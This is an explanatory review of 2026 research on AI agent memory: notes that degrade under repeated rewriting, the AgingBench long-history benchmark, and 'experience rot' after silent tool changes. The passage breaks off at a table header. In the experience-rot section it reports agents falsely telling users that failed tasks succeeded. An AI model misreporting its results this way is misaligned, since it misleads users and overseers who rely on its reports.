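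For the central test, Zhang and colleagues chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model the correct program for each, so bad feedback couldn't spoil the notes. The streamed version went through the puzzles one at a time, ten times, for a total of 190 updates to the notes. When GPT-5.4 tried the same 19 puzzles again, it solved at least 18 with the one-pass notes but only 10, or about 53%, with the streamed notes.

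Ten repeats gave a smaller gap, with 70.0% for notes written in a batch and 55.8% for streamed notes. Zhang and colleagues also ran a larger set of 33 puzzles ten times. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the stream and 38.5% after ten. They had picked puzzles that the model solved at least half the time without memory, which slightly inflates the 58.5%. The fall from 55.1% to 38.5% doesn't have this problem, since the model had notes in both cases.

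More experience also lowered scores in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent has to buy a product that fits a description. The average score was 0.64 out of 1 with notes distilled from 8 example sessions, and 0.20 with notes from 128. Three models without any memory scored between 0.18 and 0.39, so the notes from 128 sessions probably helped little or not at all.

In a related WebShop test, the notes came from 128 sessions that had all ended in a perfect purchase, but one entry still did harm. It advised the agent to look through more pages of search results if the first page had no match. The agent got stuck clicking "next" and never bought anything. Deleting the entry raised its success rate.

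### Agents that managed their own notes

A fixed rewriting procedure might have caused the decline, so Zhang and colleagues also let agents in the OpenCode harness manage their notes as they liked. Each model used its maximum reasoning budget and could inspect, revise or delete any entry. The table shows the share of 50 test puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score, and when | After 400 steps |
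|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80%, step 32 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58%, step 64 | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44%, step 64 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40%, step 128 | 18% |

All four models finished below their best score, but only GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below their no-memory baseline. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its baseline, so its notes still helped after they had deteriorated.

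Some decline from the peak is almost guaranteed in a test like this, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Luck is unlikely to explain drops of 22 points, but it could explain GPT-5.5's apparent gain, since its best score was only one puzzle above its baseline. The same caution applies to seven published memory systems that Zhang and colleagues tested. Each declined from its peak in at least one setting, but some declines were under 3 points.

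The length of the notes doesn't seem to be the cause, since padding the prompt with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy with the repeatedly rewritten notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt included instructions to treat the notes as a tentative hint and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning.

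### How a correct lesson becomes a bad one

After 190 updates, the notes from the run on the 19 puzzles had only one entry left to cover all six families. It described how to solve one kind of puzzle: treat the largest object as a frame, delete it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever is inside.

GPT-5.4 then had to solve a new puzzle by erasing every object of one colour. The grid contained a large hollow rectangle in that colour and some small markers in another, none of them strictly inside the rectangle. Following its notes, the model treated the rectangle as a frame, deleted the markers along with it, and returned an empty grid. It got all 10 test grids wrong, whereas without notes it got all 10 right with an eight-line program.

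Zhang and colleagues describe three ways that notes go wrong, and this entry shows signs of each:

- **Grouping unlike cases.** Puzzles from six families ended up under one procedure, perhaps because many of them involve deleting something. When the model had to update its notes after every eight examples, it routinely merged lessons from different families. When it could leave examples unmerged, it sorted them correctly, but it needed 568 examples before its store covered all six families.
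- **Dropping a lesson's conditions.** The procedure is correct when a frame encloses other objects, but the entry no longer included that condition. Any grid has a largest object, so the model could apply the procedure to anything.
- **Overfitting to narrow experience.** Only some frame puzzles require hollowing out the objects, yet the entry made it a fixed step. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues kept feeding the model puzzles from one family. Its notes continued to work on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

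The notes got worse in a similar way in ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, where the small model GPT-5-nano updated them 200 times. An agent using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 41 of 48 chores with the original notes, 22 with the final notes, and 19 with no notes. In the final notes, 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to light up the target with a desk lamp, which mattered for only 8 of the 48 chores. Two entries were identical, and the notes no longer included a useful tip that the agent can clean or cool an object while still holding it.

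Rewriting doesn't always make notes worse. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows another desk-lamp lesson in ALFWorld through repeated consolidation. The lesson gained support from different objects and became more general, while the details of individual chores faded, as a designer would want. This is one run, so it shows that rewriting can work but not how often it does.

### Editing does more harm than deleting

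To find out which part of the process makes the notes worse, Zhang and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to them. The scores below are from the end of a stream of 400 puzzles. In the four conditions with distilled notes, the model had to update them after every puzzle.

| What the model had to work with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No memory | 38.6% |
| Notes it could edit freely | 43.2% |
| Notes it could only add to | 50.0% |
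| Notes it could add or delete, but not edit | 64.0% |
| Notes it could only add to, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The original solutions, described in words | 70.4% |
| The original solutions, as code | 76.6% |

Free editing gave the worst notes. Deletion helped, presumably by removing bad entries without disturbing good ones. Hiding the earlier notes helped even more, which suggests that a mistake in one lesson influences the next. But a model that can't see its earlier notes has no way to avoid repeating them. When it updated after every eight puzzles, the version with hidden notes accumulated almost five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window.

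Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model loses some information the first time it distils an experience, because even the best notes scored 70.0%, compared with 76.6% for the original code. Solutions in words are a fairer comparison, since the notes were also in words, and they differed from the best notes by only 0.4 points. The loss on first distillation may therefore be very small in these puzzles. Unlike the other results, those for the three restricted conditions do not come from ten repeats, so their exact values are uncertain.

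The ranking was the same on a different kind of work. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. It succeeded 64.2% of the time without memory, 54.6% with notes that it repeatedly rewrote, and 70.1% with notes it could only add to. The full Hippo method reached 72.9%. It adds and deletes whole entries, and when two lessons conflict, it writes a replacement that specifies when each applies.

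### Keeping the episodes

The simplest remedy is to keep a record of each episode and never merge it with others. GPT-5.4-mini completed an average of 51.6% of ALFWorld chores over four repeats without memory, and 91.1% with these records in its prompt. Three published systems that distil the same episodes into lessons or workflows reached 75.3%, 69.0% and 57.1%. A model had shortened the records beforehand, but none were rewritten afterwards.

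The advantage was less clear in AppWorld, the simulated suite of apps. A distilled playbook beat the full set of episodes with two of the four models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, completed 74% of tasks with the playbook, 66% with the episodes and 68% without memory. With 100 tasks, some of these gaps could be due to chance.

Episodes can also be too specific. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that abstract lessons transferred better than raw episodes when coding agents moved to a different kind of job. In one case, an agent copied exact commands from an old episode, and the program crashed because they didn't fit the new setting. Another agent had a general lesson, which was to check how the project loads and grades its data before changing anything. It worked out the details itself and succeeded. Raw episodes probably do best when new tasks closely resemble old ones, as they do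 in ALFWorld, which has only six types of chore.

Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the episodes as evidence and letting the agent decide when to consolidate. The evidence for keeping episodes is stronger than the evidence for letting the agent decide. According to their abstract, agents that could decide were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate. But in a ten-run comparison of free and forced updates, the free agents did better with one puzzle per update (49.0% against 43.2%) and worse with eight (39.8% against 47.8%) and with 32 (55.4% against 59.0%). Agents that could only keep or delete episodes did about as well as agents that could also distill lessons from them.

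### Consolidating less, and checking first

Lessons are still useful because they are shorter than episodes and can cover more situations. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports findings from building a memory system for IBM's products. DeepSeek-V3.2 drew 290 short lessons from 147 practice tasks in AppWorld. The first version of the system condensed these into twelve rules, which "read well" but raised success on new tasks by only 2.9 points. Merging only near-duplicates left 191 lessons and raised success by 9.5 points, from 79.8% to 89.3%.

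Of the 191 lessons, 144 had come up only once, and summarisers tend to discard such lessons as unimportant. The two versions differed by 11 tasks out of 168. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences under about five tasks as noise, so this one is probably real, though each version ran only once. The result supports gentle consolidation, but it comes from a single round of merging and doesn't test what happens after 200 rounds.

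Some models do better with a few relevant lessons than with all of them. The weaker gpt-oss-120b completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its lessons, and 55.4% with about 29 selected for each task.

How often a lesson recurs is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Several episodes had independently led to the same rule for reading long lists, which was to keep requesting pages until one came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed the limit was 20, but the app returned 5 items per page by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without memory. Jayaram and colleagues fixed the rule by hand, so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty.

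An automatic check might have caught this. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should Agents Remember?* that broad lessons without conditions do more harm than specific ones, and that narrowing the broad ones repairs many of them. Their system writes each lesson as a hypothesis with an explicit condition and tests it before storing it. The lesson has to help on similar tasks, do no harm on tasks that only look similar, and leave the agent's existing abilities intact. Only 3.6% of the lessons that passed were harmful. The method needs a program that can tell whether each trial succeeded and enough computing for all the trials, and a refund desk may have neither.

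Results from such checks can look better than they are. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), after accepted updates the agent failed 9.5% of the tasks it had reliably solved before, compared with 25.9% when it was rerun unchanged. An update can hardly be safer than no update, so the system probably accepted only updates that happened to do well on those same tasks.

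Careful checking also costs money and needs a capable model. In *Holding a Steady Course*, Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026) built KEEL, which links each claim in a skill to the test results that support it and hides the claim if later results contradict it. On 166 tasks, KEEL raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 44.0% to 65.7% and GPT-5.4's by 4.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell from 37.3% to 28.9%, perhaps because a weaker model misjudges what the evidence supports. With Opus 4.6, the cost per task rose from $0.19 to $0.80, and the cost per solved task rose from about $0.43 to $1.22.

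### The record keeps growing

The number of unmerged episodes that fit in a context window depends on their length. In Zhang and colleagues' padding test, 1,200 solved puzzles took up about 733,000 tokens, so a window of two million would hold roughly 3,300 of them. Real jobs are much longer. If each record were as long as the average input in Liu and Han's simplest harness, about 40 bug repairs would fill the same window.

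The agent can instead put a sample of episodes in its context window. In ALFWorld, 64 episodes worked almost as well for GPT-5.4-mini as the full set (89.0% against 91.1%), and even 16 gave 76.8%. But ALFWorld has only six types of chore, which a small sample can represent far more easily than the varied problems of a real help desk.

Keeping everything on disk makes the agent depend on retrieval instead. Song and colleagues tracked two systems that accumulated lessons over a series of coding tasks. Both systems helped at first but later did worse than the baseline with no memory. After 400 tasks they held 270 and 665 entries. Hippo, which deletes entries, held 83 and solved at least 22 percentage points more of the test tasks than either. A version of Hippo that never deleted anything did 14 points worse than the original on old tasks and 16 points worse on new ones. These systems stored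 distilled lessons, so a store of full episodes might degrade differently, but near-duplicates would crowd the search results in the same way.

An agent could keep full episodes on disk and short lessons in the prompt, with each lesson linked to the episodes it came from. If a rewrite made a lesson worse, the agent could rebuild it from those episodes, but someone would still have to notice the problem.

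## Memory measured over 50 to 200 sessions

A plain fact, such as a customer's account number, is easier to check than a distilled lesson, which can be right for one puzzle and wrong for the next. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, planted facts in long conversation histories and tested how well ten memory systems preserved them. Systems that stored every message mixed up similar facts and often returned outdated ones, while systems that kept rewriting a short summary lost most of the facts. With a good enough model, a simple notebook largely avoided both problems.

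The benchmark is called AgingBench. Its first version, from May 2026, had seven scenarios and mostly ran for 8 to 12 sessions. A November revision rebuilt the test around longer histories, so the two sets of results aren't comparable. The results below come from the revision.

### Facts with rivals

Each history is a series of dated conversations between a user and an assistant. The six scenarios include a project manager recording decisions, a developer planning changes to a program, and someone who wants help with budgets, diet and schedules. Zhu and colleagues adapted the everyday chat from an existing set of test conversations, and a program inserted the facts at chosen points.

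In one history, the user mentions early on that their library membership number is 46912. Over the following months, they mention the membership numbers of an uncle, a cousin and ten other people. Each history contains twelve such facts, and each fact has twelve similar ones that the agent could confuse with it. Other details keep changing, such as the user's coworking space. Some questions require the agent to combine facts, for example to work out where the company that makes the user's budgeting app has its headquarters.

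The user states all twelve facts within the first eight sessions. Zhu and colleagues then questioned the agent at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50, so any later drop in accuracy reflects what happened to the memory after the user had stated the facts. A program marks an answer correct if it matches the expected name or number with at most two extra words. To check the questions, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol the whole history, and it answered 99.0% of them correctly. It also audited the questions one by one and flagged 3.7% as flawed.

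The simplest memory system, Naive RAG, is plain retrieval-augmented generation over the unedited messages. HippoRAG 2 adds an index of people and things and how they relate. Three other systems put their whole memory into the prompt:

- a notebook, in which the model adds, rewrites or deletes individual notes after each session
- Summarize, which rewrites the entire memory after each session
- Consolidating, which keeps the latest session word for word and folds older ones into a summary

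The remaining five memory systems, including Mem0 and LightMem, use a model to extract or organise memories, which the agent then searches. In the main runs, the same model maintained the memory and answered the questions. Zhu and colleagues usually tested each pairing of model and memory system on 18 histories, using eight of the twelve facts from each history.

### Four kinds of decline

Compression is the loss of details when a model shortens what it stores. The benchmark's project page, also titled *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, gives the example of a software project whose specification says it must use PostgreSQL 15 unless another database is approved in writing. After six sessions of summarising, only a vague phrase about databases remains in memory, and the agent offers to set up a different database. AgingBench measures compression as the share of facts missing from memory at session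 50.

Interference occurs when the right fact is still in memory but similar facts lead the agent to a wrong answer. Suppose a team sets a target of testing 85% of its code and later reports that it has reached 87%. Asked for the target, the agent answers 87%. The measure of interference is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50, counting only facts still in memory at each point.

A revision failure occurs when information changes and the agent uses an old version. In the project page's example, a user with a shellfish allergy learns that squid and octopus are also unsafe, and five sessions later the agent approves an order of calamari. AgingBench counts how often the agent gives a version other than the current one.

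Maintenance covers damage from operations on the memory itself. For example, after an operator deletes old transcripts, an agent that could name a shop's best-selling product remembers only that fitness products sold well. The revised benchmark tests one such operation, replacing the model that maintains the memory, and counts how many more facts the agent loses than in an otherwise identical run without the replacement.

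These kinds overlap. The agent approved the calamari because a summary had dropped the words "squid" and "octopus", so that error came from compression as much as revision. The deleted transcripts mattered only because the remaining summary already omitted the product's name.

### Storing everything or keeping it short

The table shows results at session 50 for seven of the ten systems, all using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

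| Memory system | Facts missing from memory (%) | Accuracy lost on stored facts (points) | Outdated answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 18 | 35 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Notebook | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Summarize | 56 | 21 | 13 |
| Consolidating | 97 | 17 | 4 |

Naive RAG never edits what it has stored, so it can't lose a fact. But its accuracy fell by 37 points as competing facts accumulated, and it gave an outdated answer to more than half the questions about changing details. Summarize and Consolidating did lose facts. Their low rates of outdated answers are therefore weak evidence that they handled changes well, since an agent that has forgotten every version of a detail can't give an old one. Consolidating's interference figure is also based on only the 3% of facts it still had.

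SimpleMem and the notebook did well on all three measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. SimpleMem also uses the model to plan its searches and check the results, which costs more. Its model calls for the 18 histories cost at least $8.50, compared with $3.30 for the notebook and $1.30 for Naive RAG.

The notebook's lead over the two summaries fits the earlier finding that models do less damage when they add and delete whole entries than when they rewrite freely. But the comparison isn't clean, because Zhu and colleagues limited each summary to 2% of the words in the history it replaced, with a maximum of 4,000 words, and gave no limit in the notebook's instructions. Length alone can't explain the gap between the two summaries. In one history, Summarize ended with 1,769 words and Consolidating with 1,713, yet Summarize generally kept far more facts.

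For example, a user mentions in session 4 being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence, and never mentions it again. GPT-6 Luna, using Summarize, kept the brand in its summary until session 30, but as the summary grew, the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. In each of the next five sessions, the summary exceeded its word limit even after a second attempt, so the harness cut between 159 and 630 words from the end. One of those cuts removed the brand. The immediate cause was therefore a crude rule for enforcing the limit, and a harness that asked the model to choose what to drop might have kept the brand.

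An older and weaker model, GPT-4o mini, kept a notebook on the same history and wrongly recorded VelvetEssence as a store. From session 12, it answered the question about cosmetics with a neighbour's brand, even though VelvetEssence was still in its notes. This would count as interference under AgingBench's measures, but the model's mistaken note contributed to it. After session 24, the model deleted 86 notes in a single update, leaving five. By session 40, it was naming a brand that the user's college roommate liked. With the summary, GPT-6 Luna at least said that it didn't know at three of the last four checkpoints.

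### Details that change often

The figures for outdated answers come from an extreme test. Each changing detail had 24 versions in 50 sessions, so the user moved to a new coworking space about every other session. Each history also had only three such details, for a total of 54 questions per memory system.

Zhu and colleagues varied the number of versions in longer histories of 200 sessions. After each history, they asked GPT-6 Luna for the current version and the number of versions there had been. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Naive RAG and with the whole history in the prompt.

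| Versions of each detail | Naive RAG: current version | Naive RAG: number of versions | Whole history: current version | Whole history: number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 | 69 | 94 | 92 |
| 10 | 96 | 46 | 97 | 61 |
| 20 | 53 | 0 | 94 | 17 |
| 30 | 32 | 0 | 83 | 6 |

Naive RAG handled facts with up to ten versions well, even over 200 sessions. Beyond ten versions, one search could not return them all, and the current one might be missing from the results. Naive RAG may be adequate for a home address or a preferred supplier, which changes a few times at most. Sorting the results by date might help with facts that change more often.

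Counting the changes was much harder. With 30 versions and the entire history in view, GPT-6 Luna usually gave the current value correctly but counted the changes correctly only 6% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such information in a structured form that the system updates with each change. For example, a refund desk that allows three refunds per customer should store a running count, because a model may well miscount from old conversations.

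### Finding the stage that failed

To tell failures of writing, retrieval and use apart, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions.

In the first, P1, the agent uses its own memory as usual. In P2, a program that knows the answer searches the agent's memory store and hands over every item containing the right answer or a rival, without marking which is which. This is perfect retrieval, but the agent still depends on what it wrote. In P3, the program hands over the original messages instead, again including the rivals, so neither writing nor retrieval can be at fault. If P1, P2 and P3 stand for the accuracy in each condition, then:

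- reading error = P2 − P1
- writing error = P3 − P2
- use error = 1 − P3

The three errors add up to 1 − P1, the agent's total error.

Suppose a refund assistant answers 100 questions about past customers. It gets 60 right with its own memory, 70 with perfect retrieval and 95 with the original messages. Of the 40 wrong answers, 10 are due to reading error, 25 to writing error and 5 to use error. Perfect retrieval would fix only 10 of them, so the designer should first improve what the assistant writes down. If perfect retrieval had raised the score to 90, the reading error would be 30 points and the writing error 5, and better retrieval would be the priority.

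A case from the benchmark shows why this is useful. A user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Someone called Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When Zhu and colleagues asked which bank the user's app works with, GPT-6 Luna answered StarlingBank with six of the seven memory systems in this test, and correctly answered ZephyrBank only with the notebook.

Naive RAG had found both banks. But the message about StarlingBank began with "It", and the search hadn't returned the earlier message showing that "it" meant CoinWatch. Perfect retrieval fixed the answer for Naive RAG, LightMem and MemoryOS. It didn't help Mem0, which had stored the names of both apps but nothing connecting ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. The two summaries have no retrieval step, so Zhu and colleagues skip P2 for them and check whether the answer is in the text. Neither summary still mentioned ZephyrBank.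 All six systems had given the same wrong answer, but three needed better retrieval and the other three needed to store information better.

The diagnosis probably underestimates use errors, because P3 gives the model only clean evidence. At session 50, the use error measured this way was 2 or 3% for the six systems with published figures. Zhu and colleagues then added the original messages to what the agent was given in P1. The use error stayed at 2% with Naive RAG but rose to 8% with the notebook, 12% with LightMem, 13% with Summarize, 14% with Consolidating and 20% with Mem0. Bad notes can evidently mislead a model even when it also has the right evidence. Zhu and colleagues treat the three errors as a guide to which stage likely needs repair, not as proof of what caused each failure.

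### What a stronger model repairs

A better model should help most with the tasks that the model itself performs. The next table gives the percentage of facts that agents answered correctly at session 50.

| Model | Whole history in the prompt | Notebook | Naive RAG | Consolidating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8 | 19 | 58 | 7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 32 | 18 | 44 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79 | 88 | 62 | 6 |
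| GPT-6 Luna | 94 | 87 | 62 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 | 92 | 69 | 8 |

The model writes and reads the notebook, and the notebook worked much better with newer models. In Naive RAG, a separate program ranks the stored messages, and a better model made little difference. The model still had some influence on retrieval because it chose the search terms and could search up to five times, but in the StarlingBank case GPT-6 Luna searched only once.

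SimpleMem's results support the same explanation. It gives the model a larger part in retrieval, and replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-6 Luna cut its outdated answers from 43% to 9%. HippoRAG 2 also uses the model to filter what it retrieves, but its outdated answers fell only from 70% to 59%.

Consolidation is harder to explain this way. The model writes those summaries too, yet none of the five models got more than 8% of the facts right by session 50. The tight word limit and repeated rewriting seem to make all five fail. A stronger model can therefore repair only the stages it performs, and may not repair all of those.

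The strongest models did best when given the whole history in the prompt instead of a memory system. That supports the argument that longer context windows will solve much of the problem, at least for conversations like these. But the histories average only about 2,400 tokens per session, and a single coding session can be many times longer.

All five models in the table are also small or inexpensive. Anthropic describes *Claude Haiku 5.5* as its cheapest and fastest small model, and OpenAI describes Luna as the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, in an announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Larger models might write better summaries or search more persistently, so these results may not apply to them.

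### Replacing the model at session 30

To test maintenance, Zhu and colleagues had one model build a memory for 30 sessions and then had another maintain it. GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini in one test, and GPT-4o mini took over from GPT-6 Luna in the other. The model that answered the questions stayed the same.

When the weaker GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, an extra 18% of the original facts had disappeared by session 50, compared with the run without a replacement. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, the replacement saved 21% of them. With Summarize, switching to GPT-4o mini lost an extra 24%, while switching to GPT-6 Luna saved only 3%. These averages are uncertain because the effect varied greatly between histories. For Summarize with the switch to GPT-4o mini, the standard deviation was 50 points, about twice the average loss.

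The replacement made a difference of at most 1 point to the systems that the agent searches. It also made little difference to Consolidating, but only because Consolidating would have lost nearly everything anyway with GPT-6 Luna running it throughout.

The danger in this test therefore came from letting a weaker successor rewrite or delete what a stronger model had written. A company might do this by moving memory upkeep to a cheaper model. Anthropic markets Haiku 5.5 for such work, listing summarization and compaction among its uses. Upgrading to a stronger model looks safer, but the test measured only which facts survive in storage, not how well a new model understands and applies its predecessor's notes.

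### Remembering without being asked

People usually ask an assistant to do something and expect it to remember the relevant details, rather than quizzing it about its memory, so Zhu and colleagues also turned many of the questions into tasks. For example, a question about who the user's nutritionist is might become a request to draft an email to the nutritionist about next month's meal plan. The draft has to include the right name, and a blank placeholder counts as a failure.

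Tasks like this are probably harder than direct questions, because a direct question specifies what to look up, while in a task the agent has to work out that it needs a name. If so, scores on direct questions, which make up most of AgingBench, overstate how well agents would do in real work.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a real project in which an agent overlooked information it needed. Helwig worked with Claude Code for eight months on a research program that now has 633,000 lines of code. Early on, the agent proposed building the same component in three consecutive sessions, although the component already existed and the design documents were in its context window each time. The proposals stopped after Helwig required the agent to check an inventory before proposing anything new and added automatic warnings about existing components. Both changes came at about the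 same time, so Helwig can't tell which one worked.

Helwig's record also contains failures that synthetic histories leave out. Over two months and 90 breaks between sessions, the small programs that save and fetch the agent's memories ran 78,933 times and failed 85 times. All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks. Twenty occurred on the first day, when Windows rejected some of the text in the transcripts. Others occurred because several programs tried to use the database at once. We can't tell from the record how much the memory system helped, because it covers only one project, Helwig built the system, and there was no comparison without it.

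## Tools that change without warning

In AgingBench, the user told the agent whenever a detail changed. Tools often change without anyone telling the agent, and a note that was correct when the agent wrote it can then make the next job fail. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) listed this problem as untested. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) tested it.

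In one of their examples, an agent schedules an event in a calendar service and correctly lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service later renames the field "guests". For its next task, the agent receives an updated tool description that lists "guests", but it writes "attendees" again. The service accepts the request, ignores the field it doesn't recognise, and stores an event with no participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event successfully. Another agent, which has never used the calendar, correctly writes "guests".

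Xu and colleagues call this failure "experience rot". Experience rot made agents fail most tasks after a silent change, and in some tests they did much worse than agents with no experience.

### One task, three histories

The experiment used three small services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. The agents used these services through tools defined as they are in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to other software. Each tool's definition gives its name, purpose and accepted fields. The agents could also search the current documentation and read back what a service had stored.

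Some changes affected a field or its allowed values. For example, one version of the calendar required an event's end time, and the other required its duration. Other changes kept the field but altered what its numbers meant, so that priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. Real software has similar inconsistencies. In Todoist, a task-list app, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 in others.

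An agent first did a task on one version of a service, with up to ten attempts. It then received a similar task in the same conversation. Its experience was valid if the service was still on the same version and outdated if the service had switched. A third group of agents got only the final task. Xu and colleagues ran every change in both directions, so a version that happened to suit the models couldn't favour one group. They excluded 136 of the 12,624 runs from six models, nearly all because the agent never completed the earlier task.

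Xu and colleagues also tested both complete and incomplete documentation. The incomplete version might list priority as a whole number from 1 to 4 but omit whether 1 or 4 was the highest. In those tests, the user explained the numbering in the earlier request but not in the final one.

| Where the agent could find the current rule | No experience (% success) | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
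|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, incomplete documentation | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Field or value, only in the documentation | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| Field or value, also in the tool definition | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| Meaning of a number, only in the documentation | 88 | 100 | 42 |

When the documentation was incomplete, experience helped agents a great deal until it went out of date, after which it hurt them. Agents without experience had to rely on convention. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

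A user had told the experienced agents that 4 was the highest priority, and neither the tool definition nor the documentation contradicted this. A careful person might have made the same mistake. The tests with complete documentation are better evidence that agents neglect to check, especially those where the agents could see the new field in the tool definition.

Agents with outdated experience had no such trouble with the mail client. Its two versions sent replies to different people by default, but these agents always specified the recipients and succeeded every time. Xu and colleagues had planned to report this change separately, so the averages in the table cover only the calendar and the task list.

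### The agents said they had succeeded

With complete documentation, agents that had outdated experience ended 347 of their 348 failed runs by reporting that the task was done. With incomplete documentation, they did so in 405 of 438 failed runs, and only 12 ended with the agent telling the user that the change hadn't taken effect. A keyword search sorted these reports, so a few could be in the wrong group.

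False reports are common in other settings, but less so. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found them in just under half of the failed airline and retail tasks on a customer-service benchmark. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was 3%. The higher rate in the calendar and task tests isn't surprising, because the agent had received confirmation that the service accepted the request.

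### Copying instead of checking

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it in every run. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched it before their first change in at most 6% of runs. Skipping the search is part of what makes experience useful. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with valid experience needed 3.1 model calls per task, while agents without experience needed 5.1.

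The agents didn't distinguish valid experience from outdated experience. In the text they wrote before making a change, they referred to the earlier task about equally often whether that experience was valid or outdated (24% and 25% of runs). One agent using GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed the field "duration_minutes", but used it anyway. It reasoned, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

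Xu and colleagues looked at 144 runs in which the calendar had renamed a field or restructured its requests. In 135 of them, the agent had done the earlier task without opening the documentation, yet it still repeated the old field in 61% of those runs. A successful call was therefore enough for the agent to copy, and old documentation left in the conversation can't explain most of the repetition.

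Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that agents tend to repeat what they did on similar past tasks, a pattern they call experience-following. One of their remedies is to store only episodes that ended correctly. An agent that answered questions about medical records reached 39% accuracy with this filter, compared with 13% when it stored everything. But the filter wouldn't prevent experience rot, because all the earlier tasks in Xu and colleagues' experiment had ended correctly.

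Whether an agent recovered depended mostly on whether it read back what the service had stored. Among runs that used the old method in the tests with complete documentation and full tool definitions, 94 of the 97 that read back the result succeeded, while 183 of the 184 that didn't read it back failed.

The models differed greatly in this habit. The table gives percentages for agents with outdated experience.

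| Model | Read back (complete documentation) | Succeeded | Read back (incomplete documentation) | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53 | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Inkling | 0 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23 | 25 | 20 | 2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With incomplete documentation, Qwen3.8-Flash nearly always recovered, GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes did, and the other four almost never did, so the average of 23% describes none of the models well. Qwen3.8-Flash copied its old calls about as often as most of the others, but it checked them afterwards.

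### Notes, skills and longer histories

In the tests so far, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested a memory file that the agent wrote itself, a few notes retrieved from such a file, and a skill, meaning a reusable script with a note attached. In these tests, the final tasks depended on something the user had said earlier. For example, the user might name two people as a "review panel" and later ask for a meeting with the panel.

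| Where the experience was stored | No experience (% success) | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 7 | 100 | 47 |
| Memory file | 7 | 99 | 72 |
| Retrieved notes | 10 | 96 | 76 |
| Skill and note | 3 | 91 | 61 |

Outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 53 points with every form of memory. Agents with outdated experience still did far better than agents with none, because an agent without memory didn't know who was on the panel. With outdated experience, the first request had the right content, such as the right names, in 95 to 100% of runs. The mistake was in how the agent sent it. Wiping an agent's memory whenever a tool changes would therefore be a bad remedy, because most of what the memory holds about the user is still true.

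Written notes did less damage than the full conversation. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, unedited records did best because they kept the details, but here the details were out of date. But 60 to 73% of the memory files also recorded the old field or value, as did 92% of the notes that came with a skill. Agents working from notes searched the documentation in 24 to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents with the full conversation. Xu and colleagues didn't test why.

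Agents with outdated experience did worse the more of it they had. They succeeded 46% of the time with one earlier task in the conversation, 33% with three, and 26% with ten. Success with valid experience stayed between 97% and 100%. All the earlier tasks came before the tool's only change, so these results don't show how an agent would behave if it had already seen a tool change and done worse because of it.

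### Warnings, documentation and checks

Xu and colleagues tried several ways to help agents with outdated experience. In the table, the system prompt is the standing instructions that the harness puts before the conversation, and the task message is the user's latest request. A dash means they didn't run the test.

| What they added | Success, complete documentation (%) | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation (%) | Model calls |
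|---|---|---|---|---|
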